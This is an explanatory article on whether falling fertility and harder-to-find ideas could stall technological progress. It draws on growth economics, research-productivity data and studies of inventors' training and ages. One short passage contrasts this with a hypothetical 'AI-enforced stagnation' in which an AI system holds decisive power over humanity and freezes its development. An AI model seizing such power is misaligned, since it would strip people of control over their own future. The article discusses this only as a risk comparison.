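# Civilizational stagnation from falling fertility and harder-to-find ideas

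## What it means for progress to stall without anyone stopping it

Undirected stagnation is a long halt or near-halt in technological progress that no one intends or enforces. The main argument that it could happen starts from the premise that people produce ideas, and ideas raise living standards for everyone. Each new advance takes more research effort than the one before, so a steady pace of progress needs a growing number of researchers. Researchers come from the general population, which will probably start to shrink. The United Nations considers it likely that the world's population will peak this century (*World Population Prospects 2024*, 2024). As research takes more effort and fewer people are available to do it, progress slows and perhaps stops.

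The argument comes from the economics of growth, and much of it is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. His lecture slides, *The End of Economic Growth?* (2021), start with the hopeful case, in which a larger population produces more Edisons and more Doudnas (Jennifer Doudna shared a Nobel Prize for a gene-editing method), and therefore more ideas and higher incomes for everyone. Jones then asks what happens if the population declines. He presents his answer as a study of one force and says explicitly that it is not a prediction. Other forces could change the outcome. For example, groups with high birth rates might come to make up more of the population, or AI might produce ideas without people.

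### Why an idea can enrich everyone

Ideas can raise everyone's living standards because they are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea, such as calculus, at once without using it up. An hour of a surgeon's time is rival, because no other patient can have the same hour. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, put this difference at the centre of growth theory in 1990.

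In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Until recently, millions of children in poor countries died of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids from sick children. The remedy is water with a little sugar and some cheap salts and minerals, in the right proportions. A glass of the solution helps only one child, but the recipe can help every child because using it doesn't use it up.

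Ideas lead to growth because they can be reused. To double its output of computers, a firm can build an identical factory with equivalent workers and machines, without inventing the computer again. Output can be written as Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs, such as workers, machines and materials. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2Y. Doubling A as well more than doubles output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2Y. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

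Any number of people can use the same idea without having to divide it up. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, and a larger population adds to that total faster.

Many people instead expect a smaller population to leave more land, oil and water for each person, which is correct for rival goods taken alone. Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports Jones's reply that the ideas people create are in a race with the problems they create, and that historically the ideas have won. This is a judgement about the past, so someone who expects natural limits to be more severe in future need not be persuaded by it.

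Nonrivalry makes it possible for everyone to use an idea, but patents may keep people from using it, and people may forget it, as happened with Roman concrete.

### How economists measure technology

Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually infer the level of technology from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a delivery firm carries 5 percent more parcels with the same vans, fuel and hours of work, its TFP has risen by 5 percent.

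For a whole economy, statisticians work with growth rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US agency's handbook of methods, sets out the calculation, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent, and a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour. Capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and labour for another. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Output per hour, the more familiar measure, would rise faster, because it also goes up when firms give each worker more machines of an old design.

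TFP growth is a remainder, so it reflects more than technology. Better management, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and capital to more productive uses also raise it. *Expanding BLS Data on Total Factor Productivity* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021) reports that TFP in American private business outside farming fell by 0.4 percent in 2016, though American firms are unlikely to have known less at the end of that year than at the start. Averages over decades are a better guide to technology than any one year.

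### The growth identity

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If a million researchers raise TFP by 1 percent a year, research productivity is 1 percent per million researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, turn the definition round into an equation:

growth of technology = number of researchers × research productivity

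| Researchers | Research productivity (yearly growth per million researchers) | Growth of technology per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 million | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 million | 0.5% | 0.25% |

If research productivity halves, the number of researchers must double to keep growth at 1 percent. If the number of researchers halves instead, growth drops to a quarter of what it was. After research productivity has halved five times, it takes 32 million researchers to do what one million did.

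The equation is true by definition, so the disagreement is over how its two terms behave. Many growth models assume constant research productivity, in which case a fixed number of researchers delivers steady growth forever, and a lasting subsidy that draws more people into research permanently raises the growth rate. The argument for stagnation depends on research productivity falling and the supply of researchers eventually running out. The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. That share can rise for a long time while the population shrinks, which can delay the loss of researchers, but it cannot exceed 100 percent.

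The word "effective" in the definition refers to a correction for salaries. In their figures for the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so a budget that grows only because salaries grow does not count as more research.

The choice of unit matters more. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional gain, so a discovery that raises productivity from 100 to 101 counts the same as one that raises it from 200 to 202, though the later discovery adds twice as much. By this measure, a team that added one unit every year would show falling research productivity without getting any worse at adding units. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in some ways a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A critic can fairly say that adding one unit every year is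 still progress. Falling research productivity is enough to explain a slowdown, but progress would halt only if the number of researchers also shrank.

### Births and the supply of researchers

In the long run, the number of possible researchers depends on births. The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held through her life. For example, if women averaged 0.1 births a year at each age from 20 to 39 and none at other ages, the rate would be 2.0.

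The period birth rate describes a single period, so it may not match the number of children any actual woman has over her lifetime. When women postpone having children, it can fall below the number they eventually have. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore distinguish it from the cohort birth rate, which follows one generation of women over their lifetimes. The cohort rate determines how large each generation is compared with the last.

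Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run. Where mortality is low, it is about 2.1 children per woman. Two children replace the parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can become mothers and for the slight surplus of boys among births. The threshold is higher where more girls die young or where parents selectively abort female fetuses. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in remarks that the think tank AEI published, puts it near 2.2 for humanity as a whole. If replacement is 2.1 and the total fertility rate is 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and the third generation after today's would be about 30 percent of today's size.

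A population can take decades to start shrinking after fertility drops below replacement. *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?*, from the Council on Contemporary Families, attributes this delay to what demographers call population momentum, in which an unusually large generation of childbearing age produces many births even if each family is small.

Hardly anyone would notice whether the couples they know had 2.0 children on average or 2.2. But the threshold lies between those numbers, so a population that stays at 2.0 shrinks indefinitely, while one that stays at 2.2 grows indefinitely.

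### Slowdown, halt and collapse

Discussions of falling birth rates often run together slow growth, no growth and the loss of what people already know.

Slow growth still raises living standards, but it takes longer. Income doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in about 140 years at 0.5 percent. The Niskanen Center's *Is Dynamism Doomed?* predicts that rich democracies will do no better than slow growth for a long while, with "intermittent stretches of stagnation." Stagnation in this everyday sense can mean a decade without growth in one country. That is a much smaller problem than a worldwide halt in technological progress, because the country can still copy ideas from others.

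Progress has halted when growth is zero or too small to matter. At 0.1 percent a year, income rises by about 8 percent over an 80-year life, which few people would notice. A world that stayed at that pace for centuries would be in a near-halt.

Living standards can rise without limit even as their growth rate falls towards zero. Suppose income starts at 100 and each generation adds 10. The percentage gain gets smaller every time, but income eventually passes any figure. If the generations instead add 10, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the last, income never reaches 120. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that which of these happens depends on population. A constant population keeps adding ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population keeps shrinking, living standards level off, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

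Stagnation also differs from collapse, in which living standards fall and knowledge disappears. Jones mentions Tasmania, where, as the economist Michael Kremer noted, the stock of technology declined over thousands of years. Under the population argument, living standards instead rise further and then level off. "It's not that living standards ever fall," Jones told Gilson. People would still have vaccines, electricity and computers. A population might become so small that it lost the skills to keep such things running, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

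Total output is a poor guide to which of these is happening. If the population falls by 1 percent a year while income per person rises by 1 percent, GDP stays flat even though the average person is getting richer.

### Undirected and AI-enforced stagnation

In the undirected stagnation described so far, progress stalls because there are too few people, and nobody is stopping it. AI-enforced stagnation is a halt in human development that an AI system maintains through decisive power over a surviving humanity. The two might look much the same to the people living in them, with the same medicines and machines from one century to the next. But a recovery in births or a new source of researchers could end undirected stagnation, and an AI enforcing a halt could prevent both.

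The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* counts the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, so a halt that everybody survives can qualify. The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes the same comparison for gains, measuring a burst of progress against where the world would have been without it. In a simple example that counts only technology, today's level is 100. If technology would otherwise have risen to 1,000, humanity would lose 900 if an AI froze it at 100. If a shortage of researchers would have stopped it at 150 anyway, the same freeze would mean a loss of 50, plus whatever people would have achieved once the stagnation nobody imposed had ended.

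## Why each advance now takes more researchers

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues made this the leading example in their study of research productivity, which also covers crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy attributes the study's fame to its finding the same pattern in such varied fields.

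### How to measure research productivity

For each field, Bloom and colleagues need to know how many ideas researchers produced and how much effort they put in.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of ideas as the yearly percentage growth in transistors per chip, in bushels per acre or, for the whole economy, in total factor productivity (TFP). It uses percentages because it tests the assumption, common in growth models, that research productivity stays constant.

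"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year when the average graduate earns $100,000 therefore has 1,000 effective researchers. Spending on equipment counts as the number of graduates the same money could have hired. The method also makes some allowance for talent, because if laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and add less to the total.

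The average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, pay for graduates of the same ability rose faster than average graduate pay, and using the average overstates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

### The evidence from chips, crops, medicine and firms

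The figures here come from the 2017 working paper.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 11 |
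| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | none |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | 10 |

The chip figure depends on which firms' research is counted. Intel had only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so counting Intel alone would show a 347-fold fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues avoid this by adding up research across some 40 chip firms and equipment makers, including early leaders such as Fairchild that later faded. Their most conservative count still shows an eightfold fall.

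Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at a fairly steady 1.5 percent a year, while research grew much faster. The size of the gap again depends on the definition of research. When Bloom and colleagues count work on herbicides and pesticides as well as seeds, the rise in research effort for corn shrinks from 23-fold to about fivefold, and research productivity rises slightly for cotton, the one exception among their crop results.

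The medical cases help answer an objection to using percentage growth as the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions that choice, and according to an OECD review of the evidence, many researchers do not adopt this framing. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs instead, and years of life saved for cancer and heart disease. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year less than doubled over the period, though by the end companies were doing nine times as much research. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006.

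Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a field can get easier to find for a time. The fall is only 0.6 percent a year if research effort includes all publications on cancer, not just clinical trials. Publications are a rough measure of effort, though, since scientists may write more papers about the same amount of work.

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity at publicly traded firms by dividing growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker by research effort. On average, it fell by about 9 percent a year. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because sales rise and fall for many reasons besides research. A firm that grows fast when young, for example, will usually slow down as it matures, even if its research is as good as ever.

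Research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole, as well as in these individual cases. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has, if anything, slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. The individual cases can't show that ideas in general are harder to find, because a new field such as electricity may arrive just as an old one such as steam power runs out of improvements. The economy-wide figure accounts for this possibility because TFP includes the gains from both new and old fields.

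The economy-wide figure could also mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so each product might have no more researchers than before. That is why the studies of single products matter. Bloom and colleagues concede that one objection remains. If all the added researchers went to improving existing products, the few who open up new fields might be as productive as ever. They think this is unlikely, and it would be odd for firms to keep ignoring the more rewarding research.

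### The idea production function

Economists summarise this evidence in an equation for how research turns into technology, which they call the idea production function:

growth of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and N is the number of researchers. If the constant α doubled, the same researchers would produce twice the growth.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much growth rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number raises growth by only 68 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes."

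The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder research gets as technology improves. Romer assumed in 1990 that β is zero, which means research gets no harder. If β is positive, research productivity falls as the level of technology, A, rises. This could happen because people made the easiest discoveries first, or because new researchers have to train for longer before they can contribute.

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 for their main results, partly because economists have not agreed on a value. Sequeira and Neves pooled earlier studies in 2020 and found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research, which suggests a λ well below 1. λ may be higher over the long run, since new researchers have time to find separate problems when a field grows gradually.

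To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. For the American economy, this is about 5 percent divided by 1.5 percent, or 3.4 using unrounded figures. For chips, it is 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For corn, the estimates range from 4.5 to 7.2.

Research productivity in chips has fallen fast despite their low β because chip density doubled more than twenty times over the period. Each doubling made further research only about 13 percent less productive. By contrast, TFP has a β of 3.4, so a single doubling makes research more than ten times less productive.

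Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty:

growth of N = (β ÷ λ) × growth of A

If β is 3.4 and λ is 1, the number of researchers must grow by 5.1 percent a year, doubling about every 14 years, for TFP to grow by 1.5 percent a year. After a century, TFP would be about 4.5 times its starting level, and the number of researchers would be roughly 160 times its starting level. If the number of researchers grew by only 1 percent a year, TFP growth would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent a year.

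A lower λ would not change this example much. With λ at 3/4, the same historical data would yield a β up to a quarter lower, so the ratio between them would stay about the same. The value of β is a bigger concern, because Bloom and colleagues calculate it separately for each field and period, which lets the equation fit almost any history. The figure of 3.4 describes one country over 85 years and may not hold for the next 85.

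### Whether statistics miss the value of software and the internet

Some economists doubt that technology has slowed as much as official figures suggest. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and most web searches, maps and online encyclopedias are free. A driver who used to buy a new road atlas every few years now uses her phone, so she spends less and finds her way more easily. Software also changes so quickly that statisticians struggle to tell a higher price from a better product. When they miss an improvement, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

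Free digital services can explain a slowdown in measured growth only if the value GDP misses is now larger, relative to the economy, than it was in earlier decades. Statisticians have always missed some of the value of new goods. Antibiotics, for example, were worth far more to patients than their price, and GDP never included the difference.

Even if official statistics miss many of the internet's benefits, most of the fall in research productivity would remain. Of the 41-fold fall in the United States, a factor of 23 comes from the rise in research effort and less than a factor of two from slower growth in total factor productivity. If the missing benefits cancelled out the whole slowdown, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. To keep it constant, growth would have had to rise 23-fold too, from, say, 1.5 percent a year to about 35 percent. No estimate of the value of free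 services such as online maps comes near that. Counts of transistors, bushels and approved drugs also avoid this measurement problem because they don't depend on prices.

The outlook would be better if TFP growth has been underestimated. If TFP has really been growing by 2 percent a year instead of 1.5, the same research produced more progress, and β is closer to 2.5 than 3.4. The number of researchers would still have to rise every year to sustain growth, but by less.

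### Whether ideas are scarce or markets fail to use them

Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe a group of explanations that trace weak productivity growth to a slower flow of innovations, citing Bloom and colleagues as support. But when economists measure ideas by growth, anything that stops a good invention from raising output looks like a failure of research. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives an example. Suppose breeders develop better seeds every year, but farmers either don't hear about them or consider them too risky to plant. Crop yields would stagnate, and an economist who looked only at yields would conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

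*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow as they add patents. It links American patents to Census Bureau records on private employers from 1977 to 2021. In these data, research spending roughly tripled after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues found.

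On the first step, they find no general decline. Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. They also followed individual firms over time and found that a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 percent more by the 2010s, which is still less than proportional.

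They then looked for a drop in patenting that was common to all firms and that changes in research spending could not explain. Only 2 of 18 versions of the test showed a clear long-run decline, but one of those compares ordinary patents with reported research spending, the most familiar way to put the question.

The second step, from patents to growth, has not weakened either. In 1977–1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms have in common, after Fort and colleagues allow for patents, size and age, has declined since the early 1990s. Something has been holding back firms in general, including those with many new patents.

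These results depend on how well patent counts measure ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and some patents protect trivial changes or exist mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues try to correct for quality by counting citations from other firms and by counting breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending over the whole period, though breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back. The kind of invention also changed, with manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropping from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. It is hard to be sure that a software patent and a machine-tool patent represent the same amount of progress.

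The two studies also use different units, since Fort and colleagues count patents while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. Suppose a firm holds 1,000 patents and its 50 researchers produce 100 more every year. Its stock grows by 10 percent in the first year, but by only 5 percent once it holds 2,000. The researchers' productivity is then unchanged if measured in patents but has halved if measured in percentage growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per year need not mean a faster-growing stock. They add that growth in the country's total stock of patents sped up over the period they study, which counts against the idea that inventors are running out of things to patent.

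Their study therefore weakens the argument that slow growth means ideas are scarce, but it doesn't overturn all the evidence for it. Poor marketing of new seeds might explain disappointing harvests, but not why doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as much research as it once did, since manufacturers adopted each new generation and the doubling continued.

If markets are to blame, the most likely problem is that good ideas spread too slowly between firms. The *Asterisk* article cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average American firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. The reason is still unsettled. Dominant firms may be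 better at keeping rivals from using their ideas, or regulation may protect them.

A stagnation with this cause would be easier to end than one caused by a shortage of ideas. Governments could strengthen competition or make it easier to license inventions, and growth could pick up without more researchers. But once every firm reached the best available productivity, growth would again depend on new ideas. If the average firm operates at 80 percent of that level, bringing every firm up to it would raise output by 25 percent, which is about 15 years of growth at 1.5 percent a year.

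Population may also affect how well ideas spread. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, lists demographic change among the possible drags on firms. It cites Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, who found that slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s was an important reason for the long decline in the startup rate. If new firms are often the ones that put new ideas to use, a shrinking workforce could slow progress even where research is going well.

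### Why harder ideas need not stop progress

Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, falling research productivity does not lead to stagnation as long as research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. Moore's law continued for over four decades while chip research became 18 times less productive, because the industry kept adding researchers. Conversely, growth was extremely slow in prehistory, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, because few people were looking and they had poor tools.

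In semi-endogenous growth models, ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs a growing research effort. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

American research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, while the population has grown by only about 1 percent a year. Most of the increase came from putting a larger share of people and income into research, and that share can't rise forever. If 1 percent of a constant population did research, and the number of researchers had to grow by 5.1 percent a year to keep technology advancing at 1.5 percent a year, everyone would be a researcher after about 90 years. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would take about 75 years. Spending on equipment does not avoid the limit, because a country cannot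 spend more than its whole income on research.

Growth would slow long before then, since some people must still grow food and look after children. Once the share of people doing research levels off, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, unless AI or another new source adds research effort.

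## Why researchers need longer training before they contribute

Research may also be getting harder because people have to learn more before they reach the research frontier. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the Empty Planet result), introduced this idea as the "burden of knowledge". In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), he starts from Newton's remark about seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and points out that researchers must first climb onto those shoulders.

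Children can inherit a factory, but each generation has to learn chemistry again, at a limited speed and in a limited lifetime.

### How long to study and how narrowly to specialise

In Benjamin Jones's model, a young person chooses between an ordinary job and research. Those who choose research also decide how much of their field to master:

amount of study = breadth of expertise × depth of knowledge

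Suppose it would take 80 years to reach the frontier in every part of chemistry. A student would then need eight years to master a tenth of the field. If chemistry deepens and the total rises to 108 years, she can study for nearly 11 years to master the same tenth, or study for nine and master only a twelfth.

Longer study leaves researchers less time for research. Narrower expertise gives them less knowledge to combine into new ideas, and they need partners to carry out the ideas they have. Benjamin Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and the project lagged without him.

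The model predicts that researchers will start later as the economy grows, even if there is no more to learn than before. A larger market makes inventions more profitable, which makes longer study more worthwhile. A later start is therefore weak evidence that the burden of knowledge is growing. Expertise narrows and teams grow only if knowledge deepens faster than people lengthen their studies. If people study longer and still become more specialised, there is probably more to learn before reaching the frontier.

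The model also predicts that researchers in different fields will study for about the same time. If one field required more study for the same reward, students would avoid it until the reward rose. Fields with more to learn should instead have narrower specialists and larger teams.

Narrowing expertise may be one reason β, the exponent for the growing difficulty of research, is as high as 3.4. If narrowing accounted for 1.0 of the 3.4 and then stopped, a research workforce growing by 1 percent a year would sustain growth of about 0.4 percent instead of 0.3. Benjamin Jones doesn't estimate how much of β comes from narrowing expertise.

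### Evidence from patents

Benjamin Jones tested the model using about 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. He found birth dates for some 56,000 American inventors by looking up their names and postal codes on a public website.

| Prediction | What he measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Age at first patent | Up about 0.7 years per decade |
| Larger teams | Inventors per patent | 1.70 in 1975, 2.25 by 1999 |
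| Narrower expertise | Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in another field | Down about 6 percent per decade |
| Similar training in every field | Average age at first patent, by field | About 29 in 30 of 36 fields |
| Larger teams in deeper fields | Inventors per patent, by field | 1.41 for amusement devices, 2.90 for drugs |

Teams grew in every one of the 36 fields, and lone inventors became less likely to change fields in 34 of them.

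The evidence on age is weaker. The birth dates cover only 7.5 percent of American inventors, mostly people who had not signed their patents over to an employer. Benjamin Jones also counted only first patents between the ages of 25 and 35, because older inventors might have earlier patents that the data miss. That range limits how much the average can differ between fields, which makes the uniform age of 29 less striking.

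The model's last prediction is lower output per person. Patents per American research worker fell by about half after 1975. Benjamin Jones attributes this to larger teams, because more inventors shared each patent and they did not clearly patent more often to compensate. But American teams grew by 17 percent a decade, which over 25 years would cut patents per inventor by only about a third, so something else must explain the rest of the decline.

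### Ages at great achievement

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008) studied 547 Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics, and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. Jones recorded their ages when they did the work, because the prize may come decades later. Over the twentieth century their average age rose by about six years, or about eight after he allowed for changes in the mix of fields and countries.

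An ageing population could by itself raise the average age at which researchers make discoveries. If a field has 100 researchers aged 25 and 100 aged 50, all equally likely to make a discovery, the average age at discovery is 37.5. If the number of 25-year-olds drops to 50, the average rises to nearly 42, even though researchers of each age are as productive as before.

Benjamin Jones separates the two causes by treating the chance that a discovery comes from people of a given age as their share of the population multiplied by their average productivity. He takes the population shares from American censuses, then estimates which changes in productivity by age best account for the discoveries by Americans. The estimates were much the same whether he used the whole population, only workers, or only scientists and engineers. Changes in productivity account for about five years of the eight-year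 rise, and the ageing population for about three.

Great innovators' productivity changed only at the start of their careers. They began active research at about age 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. Their output after middle age did not rise to compensate, which counts against the idea that better health or more valuable experience moved discovery to later ages.

By this estimate, a great innovator's lifetime potential fell by 30 percent. An eight-year delay in a career that ends at 65 removes only 19 percent of the years, but productivity declines with age in the model, so the lost years were among the most productive. Benjamin Jones compares this with a rough calculation that a typical research worker in the 2000s contributed 30 percent as much to productivity growth as one in 1900, and concludes that shorter careers explain nearly half of the drop. That is generous, because if shorter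 careers cut a worker's contribution from 100 to 70, other causes cut it from 70 to 30, a much larger proportional fall. The effect of a later start is even smaller relative to the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

### Whether researchers are still specialising

Research teams have kept growing. The average number of authors on Nobel-winning papers tripled from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016, according to *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025).

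*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record for individual scientists. It measures how quickly 3 million scientists entered new fields as they published more. A tenfold increase in papers came with about five times as many fields for the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, but fewer than twice as many for the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. Between 1900 and 2020, the share of generalists like Simon among new scientists fell in all ten disciplines studied, most sharply in the natural sciences.

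Researchers may have recently stopped narrowing their range of topics. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that teams grew by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2022 and that papers covered a narrower range of topics, but that established researchers worked on about as wide a range as before. The study sampled only about 1,300 individuals, but it found no sign that narrower specialization caused the recent growth in teams.

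Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. They call this the pivot penalty.

### Other explanations for a late start

Universities and funders can delay careers even when researchers do not need to know more than before. If employers start to require a doctorate followed by several years of temporary posts, scientists will begin independent work later, even if they were ready at 25.

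American biomedical research partly fits this pattern. Scientists with PhDs won their first grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004, according to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008). Forecasts at the time put the average as high as 48 or even 54 by 2016, but the age levelled off. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives a median of about 42 for a first major grant through 2025. Biologists kept making discoveries in those years, so the age at first grant must depend heavily on something besides how much there is to learn.

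Doctorates have not kept getting longer either. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* shows that the median time from starting graduate school to finishing a doctorate in American science and engineering rose from 6.4 years in 1974 to 7.7 in 1994, then fell to 6.8 in 2024. These figures exclude temporary research posts after the doctorate, where young scientists now get much of their training.

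Benjamin Jones offers evidence that researchers began contributing later over the twentieth century because they had more to learn. Waiting for grants or degrees does not seem to explain the whole delay. Economists also came to do their prize-winning work later, though few of them needed large grants, and inventors came to patent later, though a patent office does not require a degree. Jones also looked at future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a world war broke out. They finished the doctorate about two years later than others, which he takes as a sign that nobody can skip the training. But a university that requires a doctorate would cause the same delay whether or not the student needed the knowledge.

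Specialisation is better evidence than longer training that researchers need to know more, because stricter credentials would lengthen training without making people narrower. But rewards for publishing could also explain specialisation. Lin and colleagues found that specialists publish more papers a year than generalists, and that scientists tend to resemble their supervisors in how broad their research is. If universities hire and promote people for the number of papers they publish, specialists will train most of the next generation. Together with stricter credentials, this could make researchers start later and specialise more even if the amount they need to know had not grown.

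Longer lives might also encourage longer study, since graduates have more years to use it. Benjamin Jones thinks the effect is small, because a child who reached ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and people make few great discoveries after that age.

The working-paper version, *Age and Great Invention* (2005), compares innovators with athletes, who don't have more to learn than their predecessors. The ages at which athletes broke track and field records or won baseball's most valuable player award did not rise. But none of them did so after 40, whereas 41 percent of the great innovations came after that age. An ageing population would therefore affect innovators much more than athletes, so the comparison cannot rule out population ageing as the reason innovators' ages rose.

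### How new theories and better teaching lighten the burden

A new theory can make much of the old knowledge unnecessary. In physics, the age at which researchers made great achievements fell in the early twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s, when physicists had just established quantum mechanics, and then rose again. The age at which physicists finished their doctorates followed the same pattern. Existing theory had failed, so newcomers had less to learn before reaching the open problems. This supports the argument that researchers train longer when there is more to learn. The other Nobel fields had no such dip, which suggests that new theories rarely make so much old knowledge unnecessary.

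Teachers and textbook writers lighten the burden more gradually. Calculus was once at the frontier of mathematics, and many teenagers now learn it in a year. Researchers can also use knowledge they never learned. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. AI tools might shorten the path too. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use these tools become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than others.

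Christopher Esposito told the UCLA Anderson Review that ideas lose value over time, so economists may overstate how much new inventors have to learn. Benjamin Jones's measure of depth has this weakness because it counts the patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on, though an engineer may need to understand very few of them.

It is well established that researchers started contributing later in life over the twentieth century, and the physics record makes it likely that growing knowledge caused a good part of the delay. Recent figures on grants and doctorates give little reason to expect starting ages to keep rising at the same pace.

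### Shorter careers and smaller generations

A researcher who starts at 25 and stops at 65 works for 40 years. Starting at 31 leaves 34 years, 15 percent fewer.

Suppose each generation is also two thirds the size of the last, as it is at a total fertility rate of 1.4. If the same share of people become researchers, the smaller generation supplies 67 percent as many research years as its parents did. The six-year delay lowers that to 57 percent. The share of people who become researchers would have to rise by about three quarters to make up the difference.

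Low fertility does more damage than longer training. The loss from low fertility grows with every generation, whereas a single six-year delay takes the same 15 percent from each career. The loss from training would grow only if training kept getting longer. At the twentieth-century pace, each generation of researchers would lose about two more years of their careers than the one before.

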